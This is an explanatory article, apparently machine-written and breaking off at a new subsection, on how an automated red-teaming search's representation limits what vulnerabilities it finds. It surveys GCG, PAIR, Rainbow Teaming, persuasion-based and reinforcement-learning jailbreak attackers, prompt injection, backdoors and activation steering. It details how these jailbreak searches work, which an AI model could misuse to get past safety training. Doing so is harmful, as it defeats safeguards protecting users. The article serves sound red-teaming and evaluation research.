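# How an attack search's representation limits what vulnerabilities it can find

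## What an attack search is and what its representation fixes

Red-teaming a language model means looking in advance for inputs or conditions that make it misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. Writing the tests by hand is slow, so much red-teaming runs as a search, in which a program proposes an attack, tries it on the model, scores the result and proposes another. The program has to store each candidate attack in some form, such as a template with its blanks filled in, a paragraph of free text, a string of word fragments, or a list of numbers to add to the model's internal state. This form is the search's representation, and the search can find only attacks that can be stored in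 it.

### Attacks, access and the inside of a model

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get around the restrictions on a model's output, most often its refusals. Prompt injection exploits the fact that applications paste untrusted text into the same prompt as their own instructions, so an attacker can hide further instructions in that text. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in a document or web page that the model will later process.

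To plant a backdoor, or trojan, someone trains a model to behave in a chosen way whenever a particular trigger appears and normally the rest of the time. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or people would notice the backdoor. Researchers also plant backdoors themselves to create failures that they already know how to trigger.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access an attacker can have to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change at one point would shift the output. The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs. The attacker gets back either text along with the model's numerical scores for possible outputs, or text alone, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

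Inside the model there are no words. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running total at each position in the text: every layer takes its input from this total and adds its result back. After layer $l$, the state at position $i$ is therefore

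$$x_i^l = x_i^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} u_i^k ,$$

where $x_i^0$ is the embedding and $u_i^k$ is whatever layer $k$ added. The final state yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. The 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at each position. Internal values of this kind go by the general name of activations.

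Developers use attacks for repair as well as diagnosis. In adversarial training they train a model on attacks made against it, so that it behaves well under them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compare the two by cutting the model into a first part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into hidden activations, and a second part $g$, which turns those activations into an output. Adversarial training then solves

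$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

and LAT solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $y_i$ the output the developer wants, $L$ the penalty for departing from it, and $\delta_i$ the attacker's change, whose size is at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the outer minimum is the training that compensates for it. The two objectives differ only in where $\delta_i$ is applied. Words can't be changed by adding numbers to them, so for text classification Casper and colleagues apply the first $\delta_i$ to the embeddings. In both cases the model is trained only against attacks that the inner search can represent, so it may remain vulnerable to others.

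### The five parts of a search

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, treats automated red-teaming as a search problem with three components. The state space is the set of all candidates. The search goal is what the program tries to reach, either directly (such as a reply that a classifier rates as dangerous) or by proxy (such as a reply that opens with agreement). The search operation is how the program moves from one candidate to the next. The components are separable, so a designer can keep an operation and give it a new goal.

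For working out why a search missed something, three components are slightly too few. "Goal" covers both the score that steers the program and the final verdict on whether an attack worked, and these can disagree. Nothing in the scheme records how long the search ran. And the two state spaces that Lin and colleagues identify, prompts and suffixes, are both text, whereas some searches vary activations. It helps to count five parts instead:

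- the representation, meaning the form in which the search stores and varies candidates, together with the rule that turns each candidate into something the model processes;
- the step that makes new candidates out of old ones;
- the objective, which steers that step;
- the judge, which decides whether a reply counts as a failure;
- the budget of attempts or computation.

One example is PAIR, a search in which one language model rewrites prompts aimed at another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran it with whole prompts as candidates. Vicuna-13B revised the prompts, guided by scores from a second model, Qwen3-30B. The budget was three parallel lines of revision with up to three rounds each, so at most nine replies from the target. Three different judges then assessed the results, one of them also built on Qwen3-30B.

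The table shows a harmless question, how to keep basil alive over winter, in each of the four representations.

| Search | What a candidate looks like | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Template search: combinations of predefined meaningful parts | topic = keeping basil alive; role = retired gardener; setting = letter to a neighbour; persuasion = shared experience | Send text, receive text |
| Free-form search: a language model writes and revises whole prompts or conversations | "My neighbour left me her basil when she moved. It's nearly December. What should I do with it?" | Send text, receive text |
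| Token search: changes to individual tokens | How · do · I · keep · bas · il · alive · over · winter · ? · ▢ · ▢ · ▢, with any vocabulary entry allowed in each ▢ | Usually white-box, for the gradients |
| Activation search: changes to embeddings or hidden activations | Text unchanged; the candidate is a vector such as (0.03, −0.41, 0.18, …) that the program adds at one layer | White-box, plus the power to alter activations while the model runs |

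The searches in the first three rows all produce something a person could type. A free-form search could also write any filled template, and any text is a string of tokens, so the three differ partly in what they can express and partly in what they are likely to find. The search in the fourth row produces a vector for the model's residual stream, which users of a hosted chatbot have no way to add.

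### Ways to miss, and a false lead

A structural miss is a failure that no candidate in the representation can trigger, whatever the budget. If a template search uses only English phrases, it will never find a failure that appears only when the request is in Zulu.

A search miss is a failure that some candidate would trigger but that the search is very unlikely to find with its objective and budget. For example, a token search with twenty free slots can express a backdoor trigger that is one particular string of twenty unrelated tokens. But Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe; a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ of them. By Nasr and colleagues' count, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known token search,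 makes 256,000 queries in all, with 512 in each of 500 steps. Gradients can make up for that disproportion when nearly right strings already shift the output a little, but they can't guide the search when only the exact string has any effect.

An attack search can also return an unrealisable finding, which is a failure produced by an internal state that no text input produces. For example, adding a vector to the residual stream might make the model drop its refusals, even though no prompt puts the residual stream in the resulting state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly general assumptions that adding such a steering vector leads, with probability one, to a state that no prompt can produce.

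The proof covers only exact internal states, though, so another prompt might still produce the same bad answer through different ones. This happened in one of the paper's experiments, where prompts with 32 to 64 examples of harmful compliance got a small Llama model past its refusals while its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another experiment, a Llama model that had undergone LAT complied with 0% of harmful requests under a simple prompt attack and 91% under steering, compared with 93% and 99% for the ordinary version. The 91% is a real weakness if attackers have the weights. If they can only use a chat window, it is a reason to look for a prompt that works, and one failed prompt attack is weak evidence that none exists.

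### What a low success rate can mean

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which it obtains the unwanted behaviour according to a stated judge. With $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ attempts on each, replies $y_{it}$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success, Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big].$$

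Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate (ASR), despite its name, is a fraction of goals, not of attacks. A goal reached in one attempt out of fifty counts the same as one reached in all fifty. Researchers who run several attacks can also count a goal as reached if any of the attacks succeeds, which gives the at-least-one ASR (ALO-ASR).

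An attack success rate (ASR) of 2% can have three explanations. The model may have few failures, it may have many that the representation cannot express, or it may have many that the representation can express but the search did not reach. A larger search budget helps only in the third case. This is why Che and colleagues treat the failures a test finds as a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

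The bound can be very loose. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with reported ASRs near zero, and attacked each with a method they chose and tuned for it. The ASR rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, protect against prompt injection by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's instructions. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The defences were the same in both tests, so the 1% reflected the weakness of the fixed attacks.

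Even as a lower bound, ASR is only as good as its judge. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of harmless replies that it mistakes for successes. A model with no failures at all would still score the FPR. In their worked example two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes fall differently.

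### What to hold fixed before blaming the representation

When a free-form search and a token search have different success rates on the same model, the difference may not come from the representation, because the judge and the search budget can also affect the rates. Nguyen and colleagues' study tested PAIR, a free-form search, and GCG, a token search, among other attacks, on the same 50 requests and three small open models. Pooled over the models, PAIR's success rate was 46% and GCG's was 21% when a fine-tuned classifier judged the replies. Under the Qwen3 judge, which also assesses how specific and convincing a reply is, the rates were 21% and 27%. GCG's lead under that judge is nine cases out of 150 and could easily be chance, but changing only the judging was enough to remove PAIR's 25-point lead. The budgets were also unequal, since PAIR could use up to nine replies from the target,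 while GCG got a single final reply after 250 optimisation steps.

Budget alone can produce very large differences in ASR. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$, that is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and 98% with 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues analyze, in which a method that sampled 392 replies per request scored 89% and GCG, with one reply per request, scored 31%. They also asked Llama 2 7B the same unmodified harmful questions 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. A comparison of representations therefore needs a baseline that makes the same number of attempts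 with the plain request.

The objective can also cause a search to miss failures. Lin and colleagues observe that proxy goals speed up a search by narrowing it, and that classifiers used as direct goals have biases from their training data that restrict where the search goes. A token search that rewards replies for opening with agreement is unlikely to keep a candidate whose harmful reply opens some other way, even though its representation can express that candidate. This is a search miss, although it looks structural, and changing the objective without changing the representation would show that.

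A fair test of representations keeps the requests, the target's settings, the objective, the judge and the budget the same and varies only the form of the candidates. The attacks Nasr and colleagues used differed from earlier ones in several parts at once, so their striking results can't show how much the representation mattered. The budget is the hardest of these conditions to match. A free-form search calls a second language model, a token search computes gradients, and an activation search may need no new text at all, so searches that use the same number of replies from the target can require very different amounts of work. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets where possible, which at least lets a reader check whether one search is still gaining on the other when the attempts run out.

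## Searching over templates and over free text

Template search and free-form search differ mainly in where the variety among attacks comes from. It comes from the designer's list of features in a template search, and from the attacker model's output and the feedback that model gets in a free-form search. (The attacker model is the language model that writes the attacks.) Many systems mix the two, so the designer fixes some features and the attacker model varies the rest.

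### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a grid that several later template searches borrow from. One axis lists ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and posing as an authority. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination, and the whole grid is called the archive. The method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each type instead of only the best overall.

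After filling the archive with starting prompts, the program repeats five steps:

1. It draws a prompt at random from the archive and picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose present prompts do poorly.
2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the result if it shares too many word sequences with its parent.
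4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's present prompt obtained. The prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

Llama 2 70B was both the mutator and the judge. The judge compares answers instead of grading them because grades have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. Parents can come from any cell because an attack that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another. The success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B was lower when Samvelyan and colleagues restricted mutation to prompts from the same cell, or ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch.

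After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the prompts in the archives for two Llama models as successful, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are shares of cells, and the search could fill each cell with whichever request worked best. Succeeding on a fixed list of requests is much harder. On 100 specified behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each, the search succeeded on 7 behaviours according to the benchmark's own classifier and 41 according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. PAIR, using the same mutator model and twice as many prompts, succeeded on 1 and 11 respectively.

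A full grid also doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks, since one prompt can fit several cells. Removing the similarity check in step 3 raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts far more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording within a set, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The program also assigns each prompt to a cell before the mutator writes it, and no classifier checks the style afterward, so the label "role play" means only that the mutator was told to write in that style.

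In a follow-up experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts in twelve archives. The success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, using the same grid, the new prompts succeeded 39% of the time. The grid could therefore still express many attacks that the earlier archives did not contain. Those attacks were search misses, and testing only the old prompts would not have found them.

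### Who chooses the parts

People chose Rainbow Teaming's categories and styles, and the search cannot add to them. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave automatic discovery of features to future work. Other template searches define their parts differently, but people still choose most of them.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) based their Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) on a taxonomy of 40 techniques from social-science research on persuasion. A language model receives a plain request and the name of a technique, and rewrites the request using that technique. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later studies have often used only some of the techniques. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) applied the five most effective to 200 requests, and *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion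 Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) applied five to 520 requests. This saves computation, but a target that resists the five tested techniques but is vulnerable to one of the other 35 would look safe.

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, treat an attack as a small program. Its parts, called primitives, are functions that take a text and return a changed text, for example by translating it, encoding it, rephrasing it persuasively or placing it inside a role-play frame. Primitives can be chained, so the output of one becomes the input of the next. The search looks for a program $p$ with a high success rate over harmful requests $x$:

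$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H(x, \mathrm{LM}(p(x)))\big],$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the target and $H$ is 1 if the judge finds its reply harmful. In each round an auxiliary language model sees 15 example programs and writes 20 new ones, and the search tries each valid one on five requests. Programs that beat the average join the pool of examples. The best version of the search draws each example's selection weight from a Beta distribution whose mean is the example's success rate $s$ and whose variance, $s(1-s)/(\lambda t + 1)$, shrinks with the round number $t$. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks it faster. Early rounds therefore try a wide range of examples, and later ones concentrate on those that work.

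The library also contains two generic primitives. One adds any text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python code on it, so together they can express every possible transformation of a text. Doumbouya and colleagues could therefore remove the specialised primitives without removing any attack from the search space. With the full library, the 20 best attacks on GPT-4o averaged over 80% success by the tenth round. With only the generic primitives, they stayed below 70% even after 80 rounds. Scores based on five requests are noisy, and picking the top 20 inflates them, but it does so under both conditions. Without the specialised primitives, the model writing the programs lacked the guidance that named parts provide, so the search missed attacks that were still in its search space.

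Templates for attacking agents (language models that can call tools such as email or a calendar) need more slots. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes each test by its risk outcome (such as leaking a password), its risk source (a malicious user or malicious content in the agent's environment) and the sequence of tool calls that leads to the harm. GPT-5 proposes six outcomes for each agent and risk category, then writes five tests per outcome. It receives the earlier tests for that outcome and must vary either the tool sequence or the malicious content. A second model then makes each test more persuasive, using 13 named strategies and one open entry for other modifications.

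Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 28.4 different tool sequences among the 30 tests for each agent and category. When GPT-5 wrote 30 tests independently, the average was 15.6, and adding a separate step for outcomes raised it only to 18.3. Most of the gain came from showing the model what it had already written and asking for something else. These counts are of planned sequences, but in a check of unsafe runs, a GPT-5-mini agent carried out the whole plan only 63.5% of the time.

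| System | Predefined parts | Who chose them | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Ten risk categories, ten attack styles | Researchers, extending an existing safety taxonomy | Wording of the prompt |
| PAP | 40 persuasion techniques | Researchers, from social science | Wording of the request |
| h4rm3l | Library of text transformations | Researchers, largely from published attacks | Order and settings; any code in a generic primitive |
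| SIRAJ | Outcome, risk source, tool sequence; 13 strategies | Researchers chose the fields and strategies; GPT-5 proposes outcomes and tool sequences | Wording; "other modifications" |

The last column matters when a failure depends on a feature that has no slot. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request includes a table of figures. Rainbow Teaming's mutator could write a table by chance, and if the resulting answer were bad enough, the prompt would win its cell. But no cell stands for tables, so a later prompt without one would replace it if it drew a slightly worse answer, and the mutator has no instruction to carry the table over into other cells. Missing this failure would be a search miss, because Rainbow Teaming can express the prompt that triggers it. If the model misbehaves only after several turns of conversation, Rainbow Teaming cannot express the failure, because each cell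 holds a single prompt. SIRAJ has the same problem with failures that arise between several agents, a limitation Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

SIRAJ's open strategy entry gives the second model some freedom, but the model's instructions also require it to preserve the planned outcome, tool sequence and intent. This keeps the tests comparable, but it also steers the search away from any unplanned failure it finds. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that coarse categories can leave out infrequent edge cases, so gaps can remain even inside the listed categories.

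### One model writing tests for another

Free-form search generates test inputs without a template. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave an attacker model a one-sentence prompt and collected the questions it wrote. The search could succeed even if most questions failed to draw a harmful reply, because the attacker could write thousands or millions of them. They then used the successes to find more, by putting earlier tests into the prompt as examples, fine-tuning the attacker on tests that had worked, or using reinforcement learning to reward it for each harmful reply it obtained.

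Feedback narrows the search even without training. *No Offense Taken* (2023), which follows the same approach, picks five earlier tests as examples with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is a classifier's score for how offensive the exchange was and $T = 0.1$. A test that scores 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to become an example as one that scores 0.5. The procedure also cuts each test after its first question mark and discards anything that is not a question. This excludes commands, stories and messages with several parts, so a failure that needs one of them is a structural miss, even though a language model writes the candidates.

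PAIR, the search that Nguyen and colleagues compared with GCG, works on one harmful request at a time, and its attacker receives the target's reply and the judge's score before writing the next version. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) adds branching. The attacker writes several revisions of a prompt, the program drops the unpromising ones, and the attacker revises the rest in the same way. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that someone has to specify every harmful behaviour for these methods by hand. The methods can therefore find surprising ways to elicit a listed harm, but they don't search for harms that nobody listed.

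Both methods store prompts that worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a stored prompt later fails, testers can't tell whether the weakness has gone or the prompt no longer fits. Its search stores explanations instead. Before designing an attack, a language model must state why it expects the attack to work, under what condition, and what evidence would refute this hypothesis. In one case, six routine edits to a configuration file together removed a security check. The stored explanation is that individually harmless edits can together remove a control. Testers can try this idea on a quite different system, whereas a stored attack would consist only of the six edits.

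Attacks built from these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time with one attempt per new task, compared with 32.8% for the strongest of five earlier methods. Some of the difference may come from the models used for discovery rather than from what the search stores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran the discovery phase for the new method, while Qwen-3.7-Max generated the discovery attacks for the earlier ones.

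### Why a reward for success leads to repetition

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so it can push a free-form search much further than examples in a prompt can. It also tends to make the attacker repeat itself. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, write out the standard reward. In simplified notation, a prompt $x$ that obtains reply $y$ earns

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} .$$

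Here $r$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is harmful. $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the attacker in training writes $x$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the same probability for the attacker before training. The second term penalises the attacker for drifting from its original way of writing, which keeps the prompts readable. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

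Without the penalty, the attacker's average reward is just the average over the prompts it writes. An attacker that repeats one prompt with a reward of 0.97 averages 0.97, while one that writes a thousand different attacks with a reward of 0.95 each averages 0.95, so training favors the first. Training compounds this by making prompts with above-average rewards more likely, while an attack the attacker has never written receives no reward.

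The penalty softens this. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best attainable attacker as

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(\bar r(x)/\beta\big),$$

with $\bar r(x)$ the average of $r$ over the target's replies. Take two equally natural prompts worth 0.97 and 0.87. With $\beta = 0.1$ the better one comes up 2.7 times as often, and with $\beta = 0.01$ about 22,000 times as often. A large $\beta$ therefore preserves variety, but only the variety that the untrained attacker already had.

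Other researchers have added rewards for novelty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, studied how exploration methods from reinforcement learning could help. By Zhao and colleagues' account, the resulting reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{cur}} = R - \beta_1 \log p_\theta(x) - \beta_2\, G(x) + \beta_3\, S(x) + \beta_4\, N(x).$$

The $\log$ term favours prompts the attacker is unlikely to write, $G$ penalises gibberish, $S$ rewards differences in meaning from earlier prompts, and $N$ rewards differences in wording. Zhao and colleagues found a weakness in $S$, which averages over the entire history. After 10,000 prompts, one more hardly changes the average, so an attacker that has found an unusual prompt can repeat it and keep receiving the novelty reward. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt only with its nearest neighbours. They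 also set a threshold for success, so that once replies are harmful enough on average, the attacker gains nothing by making them worse and can work on variety.

GFlowNet attackers instead learn to write prompts in proportion to their weights in the formula for $p^*$, by minimising the squared difference between $\log p_\theta(x)$ and the logarithm of the prompt's target probability. That should preserve every kind of successful attack, but the attacker can only learn about kinds it has encountered. In the examples that Yun and colleagues print, plain reinforcement learning repeatedly produced nearly the same question about entering a secure network. The novelty-seeking attacker asked about network vulnerabilities in varied wording, and the GFlowNet attacker kept asking how to find out where someone lives. The prompts from these last two attackers scored as fairly diverse when measured by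 distance between sentence embeddings, a common measure of diversity.

### Training the target between rounds

Yun and colleagues' answer, Active Attacks, changes the target during the search. At regular intervals, the program has the target write refusals to the successful prompts collected so far, then fine-tunes the target on those refusals, so similar attacks earn little reward. It also resets the attacker to its original weights and empties its buffer of past attempts, because an attacker that has specialised in one kind of attack would keep trying it. The program keeps the successful prompts in a separate collection and, after the last round, trains a final attacker on all of them. The default is five rounds, by which point diversity had levelled off.

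The attacker was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the four targets had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies, and every reinforcement-learning method got the same number of reward queries. For each method, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts, fine-tuned the target to refuse them, and then attacked the fine-tuned target with prompts from all six methods. Targets trained on the Active Attacks prompts withstood 99.7% of attacks on average, compared with 91.0% after training on GFlowNet prompts, 82.9% for the novelty method, 81.5% for plain reinforcement learning and 39.6% without training. All six attackers were free-form, so the 99.7% is weak evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack.

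Comparing the GFlowNet attacker with and without Active Attacks is more informative. The table gives success rates averaged over the four targets, converted from the reported defence rates.

| Prompts from | Untrained target | Target trained on GFlowNet prompts | Target trained on Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 96.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 88.8% | 28.1% | 0.4% |

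The plain GFlowNet attacker has the higher success rate on untrained targets, so choosing between the two attackers by ASR would favor the one with the narrower range. The difference in range only appears after the targets are trained, when 28% of the Active Attacks prompts still get through a target that refuses nearly everything the GFlowNet attacker writes. The paper's headline figures, 31.28% and 0.07%, are for the same two cross-attacks on the smallest target alone. They compare two directions of attack, not one attacker before and after an improvement. The 31.28% figure had a standard deviation of 26 points across three runs, though the four-target average was steadier.

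The extra training widened the range of attacks and took only 78 minutes on top of 22 and a half hours. The range was still limited, and Yun and colleagues report attacks in 6 of the classifier's 11 hazard categories for the smallest target. One example is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. Measuring diversity by the classifier's categories can therefore count its mistakes as new kinds of failure.

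### Several attackers on one grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, put the grid back into reinforcement learning. Their method, QDRT, uses 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, 154 cells in all. The program asks an attacker for a prompt with category $c$ and style $s$, and the reward is

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\big].$$

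The two probabilities come from judge models that classify the exchange by category and the prompt by style. Because the three factors multiply, a prompt in the wrong style scores close to zero even if the reply is very harmful, and an attacker can't succeed by repeating the same attack in every cell.

QDRT trains four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles. Every 400 steps it reassigns the styles by going through the attackers in turn and giving each one the unassigned style it writes most often. It also keeps a separate store of past prompts for every cell, so successes in an easy cell can't crowd out the few in a hard one. Wang and colleagues report 27.6% better coverage of the grid than earlier methods and a 26.0% higher total harmfulness score across its cells.

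Both measures use the grid that the method trains on. The style judge must assign every prompt to one of the 11 styles, so it would label an attack of an unlisted kind with whichever style seemed the closest match. Even full coverage would show only that the attackers had reached every listed combination. QDRT addresses repetition, a weakness of free-form search, by relying on a designer's list, as template search does.

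### What each search should miss

Template search is likely to miss failures that depend on a feature its designer did not include as a slot. These are structural misses when the slots determine the whole text or its format. For example, a grid of single prompts cannot contain a conversation. When a language model fills in the wording, many of them become search misses, because the feature can appear by accident but the program has no mechanism for keeping it. One can test this prediction by adding the missing slot while keeping the mutator, judge and budget the same. If no new failures appear, the missing slot was not what limited the search.

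Free-form search should miss what its attacker model seldom writes. For the ideal attacker $p^*$ this can be made precise. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the probability of any set $A$ of prompts by at most $e^{1/\beta}$:

$$p^*(A) \le e^{1/\beta}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. If the untrained attacker writes a kind of prompt once in a billion attempts, the trained one writes it at most once in about 45,000, which a large search can reach. If the original rate is one in $10^{15}$, the new rate is at most one in 45 billion. Lowering $\beta$ raises the limit but concentrates the attacker on its highest-scoring prompts. Real training will often fall short of the bound, since it can't reinforce a prompt the attacker has never tried. Active Attacks removes the reward for familiar attacks, but each new round starts from the same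 original attacker, so the same prompts start out rare.

An attacker model may also refuse to write some attacks. Many attackers are chat models with safety training, and a refusal or a toned-down prompt would look in the results like an attack that the target resisted. The tests would then be weakest for the harms that the attacker's developer trained against most heavily. An attacker without safety training avoids this problem but may not write well enough to produce elaborate attacks.

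Finally, an attacker can't write attacks that depend on information it lacks, such as the format of a company's internal tools, or on a language it writes badly. Feedback helps only if the target's replies reveal what is missing. A template search can sometimes provide what is missing, because its designer can include a translation system or a piece of code as one of the parts.

Testing the predictions about free-form search requires changing the attacker model while holding everything else fixed. Yun and colleagues did this when they replaced their Qwen attacker with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The success rate rose from 87% to 97%, and the average distance between prompts fell from 0.78 to 0.65, though runs varied enough that the fall may be due to chance. The choice of attacker probably matters, but we can't tell from these totals whether either model found a kind of failure that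 the other could not. Testing that would require a target with a failure whose trigger the experimenter already knows.

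## Searching over tokens and over internal activations

Token search and activation search don't depend on what an attacker model is likely to write. But both usually come with design choices that narrow the search in other ways, such as fixing the request or the target reply.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, which many later token searches build on. The attacker takes a harmful request $q$, leaves its wording alone and appends a suffix $s$ of $k$ tokens. The attacker also chooses a target phrase $t$ of $H$ tokens, in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The program then looks for the suffix that makes this phrase most likely as the opening of the reply:

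$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in V^k} \log P(t \mid q \oplus s) = \arg\max_{s \in V^k} \sum_{j=1}^{H} \log P(t_j \mid q \oplus s \oplus t_{<j}).$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The method assumes that once a model has started to comply, it will usually continue. The phrase restates the request because a suffix that changed the subject could also make "Sure" a likely first word.

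A token is a discrete choice, so the program can't move a little way toward a better one. It can, however, write the choice at position $i$ as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the entry for the present token, and treat those entries as if they could take any value. Let $L = -\log P(t \mid q \oplus s)$ be the loss, and let $G_{i,v}$ be its derivative with respect to the entry for token $v$. Replacing the present token $u$ with $v$ then changes the loss by approximately

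$$\Delta L \approx G_{i,v} - G_{i,u}.$$

This estimate is reliable only for very small changes, whereas a swap takes out the whole of one token and puts in the whole of another. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to rank possible swaps, and runs the model to find out what the promising ones actually do. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program computes $G$ for every vocabulary entry at every suffix position.
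2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative values.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, each changing one token.
4. It runs the model on all 512 altered prompts and computes the exact loss for each.
5. The altered suffix with the lowest loss replaces the present one.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps. The shortlists cut this to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and the program tests a tenth of these, 512, at each step. Optimizing one suffix for 500 steps therefore takes the 256,000 evaluations mentioned earlier, plus 500 gradient computations. Each evaluation takes less compute than generating an ordinary reply, because the model only has to compute the probability of the target phrase.

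The rule for choosing swaps strongly affects how often the search succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also tests gradient-ranked swaps, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave GCG and AutoPrompt the same 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 evaluations per step, and tried to make Llama 2 7B output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 3%. Both methods could express the same prompts, so the strings that only GCG obtained were search misses for AutoPrompt.

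GCG can also fit one suffix to many requests by summing their losses. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 requests, adding each new one only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The resulting suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 other requests to Llama 2 7B.

### Token search without gradients

GCG represents attacks as tokens and also uses gradients, a suffix position and a fixed target phrase. Searching over tokens doesn't require these last three, and later researchers have replaced them while keeping the tokens.

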